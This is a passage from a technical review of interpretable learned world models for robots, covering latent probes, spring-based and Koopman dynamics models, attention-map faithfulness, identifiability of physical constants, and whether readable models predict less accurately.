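#### Accurate rollouts with poor control

Accurate rollouts don't guarantee good control either. The table's Reacher results for LeWM come from a model trained on LeWM's original dataset, which differs from the test videos. When Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWM on the same Reacher data as world2vec, its rollout score was 95.2% and its retrieval score was 85.6%, but its control reward was only 21. They suggest that the search for commands led the arm into states that are rare under random commands, where the model's predictions were poor.

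On the cart-pole, world2vec itself had rollout scores of 94% and 98% but rewards of only 221 and 232. The retrieval scores, 40% and 39%, were a better warning of these low rewards, and so was a test in which Schmidt and colleagues trained a separate network to read the true state from the latent numbers. On a scale where 100% is perfect, that network scored 39% for the bell-curve version and 80% for the contrastive one, compared with about 98% for both versions on the pendulum. A model that leaves out part of the state can still do well on the rollout test, because the test only measures how accurately the model predicts its own latent numbers.

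The difficulty seems to be extracting the state from the images. Schmidt and colleagues also replaced the images with 50 numbers, which a fixed random network computed from the cart's position and the pole's angle. Both versions of world2vec then solved the task. Their rewards fell only from about 850 to about 700 as the random network became more complicated.

The rewards in the table also depend on settings such as frame rate. The contrastive version earned 895 on Reacher at 8.3 frames per second but only 618 at 25, although its rollouts were slightly more accurate at the higher rate. The bell-curve version did better at the higher rate. Differences of 100 or 200 points are therefore a poor basis for ranking these models.

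### Recovering the equations of 71 chaotic systems

Schmidt and colleagues tested the readable version separately on simulations of 71 chaotic systems with known equations, taken from a public collection. These tests involved no images, commands or robots. A fixed random network scrambled each system's state into 50 numbers. Using one-step training, the model had to undo the scrambling and find the dynamics.

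One of the systems, Sprott A, has three variables:

ẋ = y

ẏ = −x + y·z

ż = 1 − y²

With terms up to the second degree, each equation has ten candidates: the constant, the three variables, their squares and their three products. The three equations therefore have 30 weights, and the right answer uses five of them. Schmidt and colleagues told the model the highest degree that each system needs, which was two or three. An engineer with an unfamiliar robot wouldn't know that degree.

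The sparse equations did about as well as a neural network. The researchers measured how well a linear formula could convert the latent numbers into the true state, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The median over the 71 systems was about 0.7 for the sparse equations and 0.8 for the network. When the simulator also pushed the state randomly at every step, the medians rose to 0.97 and 0.98 with the strongest pushes. Random pushes make the state vary in every direction, which gives the model more to learn from. A real robot's motion may not vary as much unless someone designs its commands for that purpose.

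There is less evidence about the learned equations. Schmidt and colleagues show them only for Sprott A, which they chose from the ten systems with the best rollouts because its three training runs agreed most closely. To compare the learned equations with the true ones, they used the simulator's true states to convert the latent coordinates, then dropped all weights below 0.1. This test shows that the method can recover readable equations, but not how often it found the right terms across the 71 systems.

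The same approach would also be difficult to use on the control models. With 32 latent numbers and one command, each of the 32 equations has 595 candidate terms up to the second degree. Even if training removed 95% of the terms, about 950 would remain in total. A readable model would need far fewer latent numbers, as in the soft-robot models of Krauss and colleagues.

### What probes can read from JEPA latents

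Researchers can look for physical quantities in the latent numbers of an ordinary model instead of building a readable one. They freeze the encoder and train a probe, which is a linear formula or small network that predicts a known quantity from the latent numbers. Training the probe requires measured values of that quantity, such as the robot's joint angles.

Positions are usually easy to recover. Maes and colleagues probed LeWM on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The correlation between the linear probe's output and the true value was 0.97 for the agent's position, 0.99 for the block's position and 0.90 for the block's angle.

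Other quantities can be missing even when planning depends on them. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a task in which LeWM has to steer one ball past another that moves by itself. Distances between latent states correlated with the position of the self-moving ball (0.40) but not with that of the steered ball (−0.0008). LeWM plans by reducing the latent distance to the goal, but here that distance was not a reliable guide for steering.

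#### Velocity

LeWM encodes one frame at a time, and a single frame doesn't show velocity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frozen in a Frame* that a larger network or longer training can't solve this problem, because the prediction target is also the encoding of a single frame. They probed the released LeWM models on four tasks. Linear probes recovered positions well, scoring about 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1, but did no better than chance on velocities, even when given the latent numbers of three successive frames.

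The single-frame result follows from the design, but the result for several frames is less certain. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recovered a simulated gripper's velocity from pairs of LeWM encodings, but with a correlation of only 0.44. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also recovered velocities from three frames, using nonlinear probes. The movement between two frames is small, so different trained models and probes may easily give different results.

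To solve this problem, Zhang and colleagues split the latent state into a pose part, computed from one frame, and a motion part, computed from the differences between successive poses. Their model predicts both. They tested it on tasks where a system had to reach a goal and stop there. The final distance from the goal was 55% lower on a pendulum and 64% lower on a cart-pole than with a model that received only the current frame. world2vec avoids the problem by encoding three frames together, for both the starting state and the prediction target.

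#### Adding supervision from the robot's own sensors

Yan and colleagues worked with a simulated arm that moves a cube. Probes on LeWM's latent states predicted the gripper's opening well but its rotation around the vertical axis poorly (a correlation of at most 0.11). The researchers then trained a new model, PSG-JEPA, with two additional targets. One small network predicted the arm's joint angles and the gripper's opening and pose from each latent state. Another predicted how much the joint angles changed between two latent states. The researchers discarded both networks after training.

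With this supervision, the correlation for the gripper's rotation rose to 0.94 with a linear probe, which isn't surprising because rotation was one of the training targets. The correlation for the gripper's velocity also rose, from 0.44 to 0.69, even though velocity wasn't a target. Rollouts became more accurate too, and after 30 steps the error in the predicted latent numbers was 67% lower than LeWM's.

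On a real two-armed robot, controllers built on PSG-JEPA's encoder succeeded in 79% of trials, averaged over three tasks that involved placing objects and pouring water, compared with 60% for controllers built on LeWM's encoder. None of the controllers used the learned dynamics, so the results support PSG-JEPA's encoder but provide no evidence about its dynamics.

#### Adding supervision without sensors

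Zu, Przystupa and colleagues (2026), in *Σ-LeWM*, also changed LeWM's training, but used only the video and the commands. Their model learns to match each latent state with the next state and the command that led there, and to match each command with the states before and after it. It also trains on predictions several steps ahead. The table gives the scores of linear probes on the task with the arm and the cube (1 is perfect), and the success rate of planning in simulation:

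| Training | Gripper position | Cube position on the table | Position of gripper relative to cube | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 66.5% |
| LeWM with multi-step predictions | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 71.0% |
| Σ-LeWM | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 82.6% |

Multi-step training alone made the gripper easier to locate but removed much of the information about the cube. This may be because the gripper is more useful to encode for long predictions, since it follows the commands directly, while the cube moves only when the gripper moves it. The additional losses in Σ-LeWM restored most of the information about the cube. An engineer who trains a model on long rollouts, as world2vec does, should therefore check that its latent numbers still describe the objects the robot handles.

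A higher probe score doesn't always mean better control. When Yan and colleagues removed the targets for the robot's state from PSG-JEPA, the average score of the linear state probes fell from 0.94 to 0.69, about the same as LeWM's, but planning success fell only from 95.0% to 93.3%. When they instead removed the targets for joint-angle changes, the probe score stayed at 0.93 and planning success fell to 81.3%. For planning, encoding how the robot had moved in the latent numbers mattered more than encoding its pose.

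## What an engineer can and cannot read from a learned model

A readable model should let an engineer read physical quantities without the measured values that a probe needs. The table shows what each model lets an engineer read, for systems that have a rest pose:

| Model | Rest pose | Natural frequencies | Direction of restoring force | Order of parts | Influence of each command | Physical constants |
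|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-as-inverse-graphics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Engineer supplies it | Yes | Yes, in pixel units |
| Lagrangian dynamics from images | Yes | For small swings | Yes | Engineer supplies it | Yes | Ratios only |
| NewtonianVAE | No | No | No | Which joint each number follows | Yes | No |
| Coupled oscillator network (CON) | Yes | For small swings | In latent space only | No | In latent space only | No |
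| Visual Oscillator Network (VON) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the image | Yes | Yes, as arrows | Ratios only |
| Strain model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with lengths | Engineer supplies it | Yes, in newtons and metres |
| Neural Jacobian Field | Only how it shifts | No | No | No | Yes, at every point | No |
| world2vec with short equations | By solving the equations | By calculation | In latent space only | No | Not tested | Only with the true states |

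"Yes" means that an engineer can see or calculate the quantity, even if nobody has compared it with a real robot. The strain model has the fullest row, but its evidence comes from simulated robots. Some readings only reproduce what the researchers put in. For example, Krauss and colleagues train the VON on a picture of the resting robot, so a correct rest pose isn't a new finding.

### Why video fixes frequencies but not masses

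Take the oscillator from the background section, with m = 1, d = 2 and k = 25, and multiply its whole equation by 4:

4·a + 8·v + 100·x = 4·F

An oscillator with m = 4, d = 8 and k = 100 therefore moves exactly like the original if the force on it is also four times as large. The camera records the motion and the program records the command, but neither records the force. In most of these models, a neural network turns the command into a force, and it can learn the larger force as easily as the smaller one.

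The encoder can also change the scale of the positions. Suppose it outputs z = 2x. Replacing x with z/2 in the original equation gives an oscillator with m = 0.5, d = 1 and k = 12.5 under the original force. All three descriptions fit the same video:

| Description | m | d | k | Force that holds the mass at x = 0.2 | Natural frequency (rad/s) | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
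| Equation multiplied by 4 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Positions doubled | 0.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the equation by c and the positions by s scales the mass m, damping d and stiffness k by c/s. This factor cancels in the natural frequency √(k/m) and the damping ratio d/(2√(km)), so neither changes. To get a stiffness in newtons per metre, an engineer needs known forces to determine c and known lengths to determine s. The camera's frame rate already fixes the unit of time.

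A nonlinear encoder stretches some distances more than others, so the argument holds only for small swings around the rest pose, where the stretching is nearly uniform.

An engineer can calculate frequencies and damping ratios from any Koopman matrix, even if the model has no masses or springs. The update matrix for this oscillator, with steps of 0.02 seconds, has the rows (0.99, 0.0192) and (−0.5, 0.96). Its eigenvalues, which describe how a motion shrinks and turns at each step, are 0.975 ± 0.0968i. They correspond to a natural frequency of 5.05 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.202, which differ slightly from 5 and 0.2 because of the time step. The main thing an oscillator model can add is where the forces act and in which direction.

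Even if video can determine a quantity in principle, a particular recording may determine it poorly. If a command pushes the example oscillator back and forth once every ten seconds, the mass moves only about 1.5% farther than a massless, undamped spring would, so the video contains almost no information about the natural frequency. Krauss and colleagues used pressures that varied at 0.04 to 2 cycles per second, and joined the sequences with gradual transitions to reduce natural oscillations. An engineer who wants to read frequencies should instead include recordings in which the robot swings freely.

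#### Mixing the oscillators

With several oscillators, the encoder can also mix their positions. Take the two spring-joined masses from the VON section, each with a mass of 1. Their stiffness matrix was

K = [5, −3; −3, 4]

If the encoder outputs two suitable mixtures of the positions instead, the masses stay at 1 and the matrix becomes

K = [7.54, 0; 0, 1.46]

No spring joins the oscillators now, and each one represents a pattern of motion involving both masses. Both descriptions have the same natural frequencies, 2.75 and 1.21 radians per second.

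This is why the individual springs of a CON have no fixed meaning. Stölzle and Della Santina use the same freedom when they change coordinates in their stability proof.

Even the frequencies of a CON may not all belong to the system it models. The simulated mass on a spring has one natural frequency, √(2/0.5) = 2 radians per second, but the network that models it has four oscillators and so may have others. An engineer should look for each frequency in the decoded motion before attributing it to the robot.

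### What the VON's constraints settle

The VON's attention coupling loss compares how fast each pair of masses approaches or separates in the latent space with how fast it does so in the picture. This penalizes an encoder that mixes the masses or stretches the coordinates of one mass more than those of another.

The loss divides each speed by the pair's average speed, so doubling all the latent numbers leaves it unchanged. Rotating the whole latent arrangement also leaves it unchanged. Neither change affects the arrows in the diagram, because the program calculates how each mass's image position changes with its latent coordinates and uses the result to convert the latent forces.

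The stiffness matrix must also be symmetric, which means that two masses joined by a spring pull on each other equally. This prevents training from scaling each mass separately. Doubling only the first row of the matrix above, for instance, would give

[10, −6; −3, 4]

and the two entries for the shared spring would no longer agree.

Multiplying every mass, damping, stiffness and force by the same factor changes none of the losses, so the diagram gives only ratios, such as one spring being twice as stiff as another.

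Even the ratios depend on how well training matched the latent arrangement to the image. Krauss and colleagues also assume that distances in the image are proportional to distances on the robot, which is false if part of the robot bends towards the camera. The original VON also restricts the damping matrix to a weighted sum of the mass and stiffness matrices, so two learned weights and the natural frequencies determine every damping ratio.

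#### Fixing the scale with a ruler and a pull

An object of known size in the picture sets the length scale. Khanbayov and colleagues use a checkerboard for this in their benchmark of real videos. One known force then determines the remaining factor, which scales every mass, damping and stiffness. Suppose a model gives a stiffness of 100, and a pull of 5 newtons moves the real mass by 0.2 metres. In the model, holding the mass there takes a force of 100 × 0.2 = 20, so one newton equals four of the model's units. Dividing all these values by 4 converts the whole network to physical units.

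A second pull at a different point tests the model, because no free factor is left that could be adjusted to hide an error. Strain models give results in physical units without this step by assuming that the actuator forces and the distances between the marks are known.

A scale can't rescue a constant that has the wrong name. For a dropped ball, Khanbayov and colleagues give the true law as z″ = −g but fit the form

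z″ + β·z′ + α·z = 0

and treat α as an estimate of gravity that needs calibration. Without the β term, this equation makes a ball at twice the height accelerate twice as fast, whereas a real ball accelerates equally at both heights. The units also disagree, since α is in 1/s² and g in m/s². At best, α stands in for gravity near one height.

Khanbayov and colleagues' equation for two colliding pendulums has a similar problem. It joins the pendulums with a spring-like force that acts even when they are far apart. The researchers warn that the fitted constant is an effective interaction strength with no direct physical counterpart in the contact.

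### The networks around the readable part

In a VON, neural networks still encode the image, draw the prediction and turn pressures into forces. If the encoder makes a mistake, the force diagram looks clear but shows forces for the wrong pose.

The network that computes the forces can also learn part of the dynamics. In Krauss and colleagues' first study, it receives the current pressures and four earlier sets, which may reach back about 67 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. If the silicone delays the robot's response, training can represent the delay as damping or as a force that arrives late. Both can fit the video, so the learned damping may differ from the damping measured in a bench test even when the predictions are good.

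The other models differ in how much of them a person can read. In physics-as-inverse-graphics, a person can inspect the pasting decoder too. Valadas and colleagues use no neural networks, but their image processing has to find every mark correctly. A neural network produces the Jacobian field of Li and colleagues, so an engineer can inspect the matrix for a given photograph but not the calculation that produced it.

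### What an attention map is evidence of

An attention map gives each latent number's share in drawing each pixel, but a large share doesn't guarantee a large effect on the pixel. The decoder of Krauss and colleagues expands a latent number z into a list of features, W·z + b, then multiplies them by the share. The constant b doesn't depend on z, so the map can be bright at a pixel that would hardly change if z changed. The decoder also computes the shares from all the latent numbers together, so changing one number can alter a pixel indirectly by shifting the shares of the others.

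An engineer can check for both effects without the robot by changing one latent number slightly, decoding the picture, and comparing the pixels that change with the bright part of the map. Krauss and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Even a map that passed would only describe how the latent numbers draw the image. One of them might draw the robot's shadow, which moves with the robot but exerts no force on it. To find out what moves a part, an engineer has to change a command and observe the result, as Li and colleagues did with random commands.

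#### The "attention is not explanation" dispute

Researchers who study language models have argued about a similar question. Many of these models compute a weight for each word in a text, and people often read a large weight as a sign that the word determined the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested whether changing the weights would change the output. Shuffling them at random often changed it very little, and weights constructed to emphasise entirely different words could give effectively the same prediction.

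A reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" challenged this test. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the constructed weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the first paper hadn't proved that attention is useless as an explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) points out that this reply weakens the original claim without showing that attention explains the output. In its own tests, the attention modules were robust to such manipulation, which suggests that the weights could serve as a proxy for an explanation.

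Part of the disagreement comes from judging explanations by two different standards. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually uses. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other.

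Attention weights can look sensible to people without identifying the word that most influences a model's output. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) found that people preferred specially trained attention weights in 34.7% of about 700 comparisons, preferred ordinary ones in 18.0%, and rated the rest as ties. They judged the trained weights sensible in 93.3% of cases. But using those weights to find the most influential word took about 17 tries, more than the random baseline.

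These results don't carry over directly to the VON, because its decoder adds up weighted features and then processes each pixel separately. That makes it closer to the simple weighted-average models that behaved better in *Attention is not Explanation*. But even when a map outlines the robot neatly enough to be plausible, only a test like the one with the altered latent number can show whether it is faithful.

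Attention maps also can't show whether raising a latent number moves the tip left or right, because attention shares are never negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) requires a faithful explanation to show both an input's importance and whether its effect is positive or negative.

### Do readable models help people?

None of the robot studies seems to have tested whether engineers interpret its diagrams, maps or equations correctly. The evidence comes from other kinds of models and is mixed.

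Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran human experiments on tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance. They concluded that even on these tasks, attention maps were not suitable for increasing people's trust in a model and reliance on it.

More trust is only useful if the model is right, so a better test is whether people notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. The formula had either two features or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

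In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. Following those predictions would have made their own estimates more accurate, but they followed them no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature formula.

The last two apartments were unusual, and the formula priced them much too high. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

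Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for the reason in their next two experiments. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the formula, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, some saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the formula less when there was no message, but the message essentially eliminated the difference. The researchers suggest that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual apartment.

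The participants were laypeople, and robot engineers might do better. The researchers, as experts, saw from the formula's large coefficient for bathrooms that it would fail on apartments with too many of them, and they designed the test cases accordingly. An engineer could similarly predict from a VON's linear springs that it will be wrong where real silicone stiffens.

A force diagram can look balanced at an untried pressure even when it is wrong. The experiments also suggest that the software could warn the engineer when a pressure or pose lies outside the training range, and could ask for the engineer's own prediction before showing the arrows.

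### Tests that would settle a reading

The easiest way to test whether the video determined a learned property is to train the model again from different random starting values. If the order of the masses or the ratio of two stiffnesses changes, the video didn't determine it. Stölzle and Della Santina could pick the CON with the most even stiffness from three runs, which implies that the learned stiffness varied between runs. Krauss and colleagues show only one VON for each robot.

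An engineer who compares runs to check a reading should allow only differences that don't affect that reading. For a VON, these are a common scale, rotation and shift. The conversion that Schmidt and colleagues allowed between runs would hide the mixing of oscillators described above. Even when runs agree, the model may still predict poorly. LeWM's runs agreed almost perfectly, but its long predictions failed.

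An engineer should also repeat the training with different starting values for the physical constants. If the estimates stay close to their starting values, either the code is faulty or the video contains too little information to determine the constants. Khanbayov and colleagues found that an error in Castañeda Garcia and colleagues' training code kept the constants from being updated.

A value used to check a learned model should be measured independently. Khanbayov and colleagues label each reference value in their benchmark as "direct" or "fitted", because they obtained the damping values by fitting curves to recorded motion. If a learned value matches a fitted one, that shows only that two fits to the same kind of data agree.

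#### Adding a known mass

A known mass tests a reading more severely, because the engineer knows what should change. If the example oscillator swings at 5 radians per second, attaching 0.44 kilograms lowers this to 4.17. The original mass follows from the two frequencies:

m = 0.44 / ((5/4.17)² − 1) = 1 kilogram

The stiffness is then 1 × 5² = 25 newtons per metre, and finding it requires no measurement of force or length. Apart from the common factor, a VON retrained on the loaded robot should have a larger mass where the weight is attached and the same springs as before. If the robot hangs or stands, the calculation must also include gravity's pull on the weight.

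No published VON, CON or strain model seems to have been tested this way. Li and colleagues hung weights from their soft platform, but this tested only the controller, and their model has no mass to compare. The closest equivalent is Jaques and colleagues' changed-gravity test, which supports their reading of g, but only in simulation.

#### Planting a fault

The most practical test is to damage a robot secretly and ask engineers to find the fault. The researchers could block an air chamber, replace a segment with a stiffer one or move the lamp so that the encoder makes mistakes. Two groups of engineers would get the video and, as in the apartment experiments, the same predictions, but only one group would also get the force diagram. Some robots should be healthy, so that the researchers can also count false alarms. The researchers should register their hypotheses in advance.

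None of the robot studies reports a blind test with engineers. Hu and colleagues came closest with their experiment on a bent robot link, but they knew about the damage and didn't compare engineers with and without the model.

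## Whether readable models predict less accurately

Engineers often expect a readable model to predict less accurately than an unrestricted neural network, because each readable part limits the motions the model can describe. The robot studies give no single answer. Some changed the decoder and others the dynamics, and a model that predicts poorly may still control a robot well. It helps to ask four separate questions:

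| Question | Answer so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a readable decoder cost accuracy? | Usually not | The attention decoder cut rollout error by 3.5 to 5.8 times on the two-segment robot, but the VON did worse than plain oscillators on the simpler one-segment robot |
| Does restricting the dynamics to springs cost accuracy? | Yes in prediction, less in control | The VON had 6.7 times the rollout error of the best Koopman model, but only 20% more error on the real robot, leaving out the upswings |
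| Does worse prediction mean worse control? | Not reliably | CON had a 47% higher prediction error than a neural ODE but a 26% lower tracking error; TD-MPC2 earned high rewards with inaccurate rollouts |
| Which model does best outside the training range? | The one with the right equation | Under stronger forces, the strain model's error was 25 times smaller than the next-best model's, while CON missed by more than four robot lengths |

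On recorded data, Krauss and colleagues found that the attention decoder improved the rollouts and planned pressures of the Koopman and oscillator models, but this pattern did not hold for the general neural network.

### What a model gives up by using springs

In the two-segment models of Krauss and colleagues, using springs reduces the number of adjustable values in the dynamics. The Koopman model multiplies its 20-number latent state by a matrix with 400 adjustable entries. The original VON has only 72 adjustable numbers in its mechanics: 55 stiffnesses, 5 masses, 10 rest coordinates and 2 damping weights. Both models also use a neural network to process the pressures.

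Some of the extra freedom lets a Koopman model compensate for errors in other parts of the system. Suppose the encoder's velocities are all 10% too low. A Koopman matrix can multiply them by about 1.1 when it updates the positions. An oscillator model has to move each position by exactly its velocity times the time step, so training must correct the encoder instead.

The gap shrank to a factor of 3.3 in the follow-up study, which also gave the VON a full damping matrix. The original gap may therefore be partly due to the restricted damping, the training method, or both.

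The 20% gap on the real robot could understate the difference between the models. The errors (multiplied by 1,000) were 6.55 for the VON and 5.45 for the Koopman model, and both include errors that neither model caused, such as blur in the target pictures. If these shared errors made up 4 units of each score, the remaining errors would be 2.55 and 1.45, a gap of 76%. Nobody has measured the shared errors, but the gap was also small in the test of planned pressures, where the average errors were 15.44 kilopascals for the VON and 13.79 for the Koopman model.

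### Which physical assumptions improve prediction

Two older benchmarks tested whether physical assumptions make learned models more accurate. Their models used general neural networks to compute the energies, so they weren't readable, but readable models make many of the same assumptions.

*Which priors matter?* (Botev, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) compared seven kinds of model on 17 simulated datasets, most of them videos. The datasets covered systems including springs, pendulums, orbiting bodies, molecules and a camera moving around a room. Two of the models were energy-based. One learned a Lagrangian, as Zhong and Leonard's model does, and the other a Hamiltonian, which describes the same mechanics using momentum instead of velocity.

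The models trained on sequences of 65 frames and then had to predict 256 to 1,000 steps. The score was the share of this time that passed before the image error first exceeded a set limit. The table shows four of the datasets:

| System | The two energy-based models | Neural ODE | Neural ODE also trained backwards in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orbiting bodies | 29% and 34% | 100% | 99% |
| Pendulum | 11% and 15% | 26% | 45% |
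| Mass on a spring, with friction and varied colours | 41% and 0% | 98% | 26% |
| Matching pennies, a two-player game | 85% and 85% | 54% | 76% |

Across all 17 datasets, the energy-based models ranked 4.2 and 4.5 out of seven on average. The neural ODE averaged 2.9, or 2.5 when it also learned to run backwards. Botev and colleagues concluded that the useful assumptions were simpler than an energy function. Models did better when they treated time as continuous, predicted the change in the state instead of the new state, and could run both forwards and backwards.

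The energy-based models had one advantage. When they learned a system well, their long predictions were consistently good, while the other models' accuracy varied more between test sequences.

Friction breaks the energy-based models' assumption that energy is conserved, and the neural ODE did far better than those models on the spring with friction. Training backwards didn't suit the spring with friction either, but it raised the neural ODE's score on a pendulum with friction from 16% to 30%. The effect of a wrong assumption therefore seems to depend on the system.

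The energy-based models may also have done poorly because they had ordinary encoders and no help finding suitable coordinates. Without its built-in geometry, Zhong and Leonard's model had the same trouble on the cart-pole.

#### Taking a Hamiltonian network apart

In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained models on the simulators' true states instead of images. This let them test the assumptions in a Hamiltonian network one at a time.

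These networks conserve the energy they have learned, which may differ from the real energy, although many researchers had credited their accuracy to energy conservation. Suppose the background section's oscillator, with mass 1 and stiffness 25, has no damping, and a model learns the correct mass but a stiffness of 26. If the mass starts at rest at x = 1, the real energy is 12.5, but the model's energy is 13. When the predicted mass passes x = 0, all of the model's energy is kinetic, so the real energy of that predicted state is also 13, which is 4% too high.

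Gruver and colleagues found that models with the same rollout error strayed from the system's real energy by about the same amount, whether or not they were Hamiltonian. They also found that training neural ODEs with a penalty that pushed them towards Hamiltonian dynamics did not consistently improve them.

Most of the benefit came from second-order structure, where the network predicts only accelerations and the position changes only through the velocity. Adding this structure to a neural ODE brought its accuracy close to that of the Hamiltonian networks. The Hamiltonian networks were still more accurate on multi-link pendulums described by angles, because the energy of these systems has a much shorter formula than the accelerations and is easier to learn.

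The researchers then tested the models on a standard collection of robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot because they fit even the training data poorly. The neural ODE with second-order structure did best. Second-order structure remains valid when motors and contact with the ground change a robot's energy.

Second-order structure is less reliable when a model has to learn its coordinates from images. The mechanical neural ODE of Stölzle and Della Santina, which has this structure, clearly beat the plain neural ODE on the two- and three-segment soft robots but did worse on the other four systems. One possible reason is that the latent coordinates an encoder finds don't have to behave like mechanical positions.

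### Short formulas against neural networks on a robot arm

*Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar, 2025) compared readable formulas with neural networks on two seven-joint arms. The models used joint measurements, not video, and predicted the motor torques behind a given motion, which is the reverse of what a dynamics model does.

The researchers tested two ways of finding formulas. Symbolic regression looks for a short, accurate formula built from the inputs, constants and a few operations (here addition, subtraction and multiplication). Sparse regression, the method behind SINDy, instead picks terms from a fixed list.

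The table gives the relative torque error, averaged over the seven joints:

| Method | Simulated arm, training data | Simulated arm, new motions | Real arm, training data | Real arm, new motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Sparse regression | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 20.2 |
| Neural network | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The simulated test strongly favoured formulas. The 49 inputs already included the exact torques due to inertia, gravity and the joints' effects on each other, so a correct formula only had to add these up and include damping proportional to the joint's speed. Both methods found this formula, with a damping coefficient of 6.72 for the first joint (true value 6.75). The neural network received the same inputs but did not learn the sum accurately.

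The real arm was harder because its cables, friction and sensor noise don't follow the standard equations exactly. For every joint, symbolic regression had a lower error on the new motion than sparse regression or the neural network. Its error was almost the same as in training, so it had not overfitted.

Sparse regression overfitted badly. With 49 inputs, there are 1,275 possible terms up to the second degree for each joint. The training data came from only three recordings of about a minute each, so many of these terms could fit chance patterns. Although sparse regression favours short equations, the formulas it produced here were too long to read or to print in the paper.

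Even the best formulas from symbolic regression were off by more than 40% of the typical torque on average, assuming relative error is defined in the usual way. Mower and colleagues also tried using the arm's standard equations of motion and fitting only the remaining error with symbolic regression. This didn't improve the average relative error on the new motion (0.47).

Reading a formula can reveal where it will fail. For the real arm's first joint, symbolic regression found a torque that depends on the joint's speed v as

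v·(4.72 − v²)

At 1 radian per second this gives 3.72, which looks like friction. Above 2.17 radians per second, the expression becomes negative, so the motor would have to brake the joint to keep it turning at a constant speed. Friction can't have that effect, so an engineer who noticed the change of sign would know not to use the formula at higher speeds without testing it there.

The experiment used one network design and one test recording from the real arm, so a better-tuned network might close the gap. The researchers also didn't use any of the models for control.

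### Is the trade-off a myth?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She criticises a chart from a US defence research programme that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

Her claim is strongest when the inputs already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age. For example, three simple rules based on age and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that requires more than 130 factors.

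Rudin also argues that a single comparison on fixed data misses a benefit of readable models. When people can see what a model has learned, they can find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1% on the same data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved accuracy much more. None of the robot studies seems to have measured such an improvement.

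She also warns that removing parts of a complex model can create an artificial trade-off. The comparison between the VON and the Koopman model comes close to this. The VON's springs only restrict the Koopman matrix, so with the same encoder and decoder, the best unrestricted matrix must fit the training data at least as well. Finding out whether the restriction helps requires testing both models on new data.

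The robot results fit Rudin's condition about meaningful inputs fairly well. Symbolic regression used joint angles and torques, the strain model used tracked positions, and both predicted new motions more accurately than neural networks. The VON had to find its own coordinates in raw pixels and predicted less accurately than the best Koopman model. However, the strain model also used the same equation as the simulator, so meaningful inputs were not its only advantage.

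*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) extends the argument to computer vision and robots. It cites interpretable models that solve the hardest vision benchmarks, and argues there is no reason an interpretable robotic surgeon should do worse than a black box. The claim about surgery is a prediction, not an experimental result. A surgical robot also has to deal with contact and soft tissue, which image-recognition benchmarks don't test.

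#### When the assumed structure is wrong

The main objection to Rudin's argument in robotics is that many readable models assume a particular kind of physics and predict less accurately where that assumption fails. Two examples are the Hamiltonian networks on the MuJoCo robots and the spring with friction.

The snapping gripper from the background section shows the problem most clearly. Suppose it is open at x = −1 and closed at x = 1, and moves under the force

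F = x − x³

The force is zero at both poses. It is also zero at x = 0, but the gripper can't stay there, because the slightest push sends it to one side. The linear spring that best fits measurements spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 has a stiffness of 0.35 and a rest position of 0. This model therefore predicts that the gripper settles half-open, where the real gripper can't stay, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the prediction.

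The engineer may have chosen the wrong readable model. The formula x − x³ is as short as a spring's, and symbolic or sparse regression could find it. Stölzle and Della Santina similarly suggest extending CON to allow several rest poses, sticking friction or repeating motions. They also list systems their method may not suit at all, such as mobile robots and systems with delayed observations.

But somebody has to notice that the structure is wrong before replacing it, and a more flexible replacement may be harder to read. The neural ODE with second-order structure could handle the MuJoCo robots partly because it assumed little about their forces. It computed accelerations with a general network, from which an engineer couldn't read a mass or a stiffness.

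### Weaknesses in the comparisons

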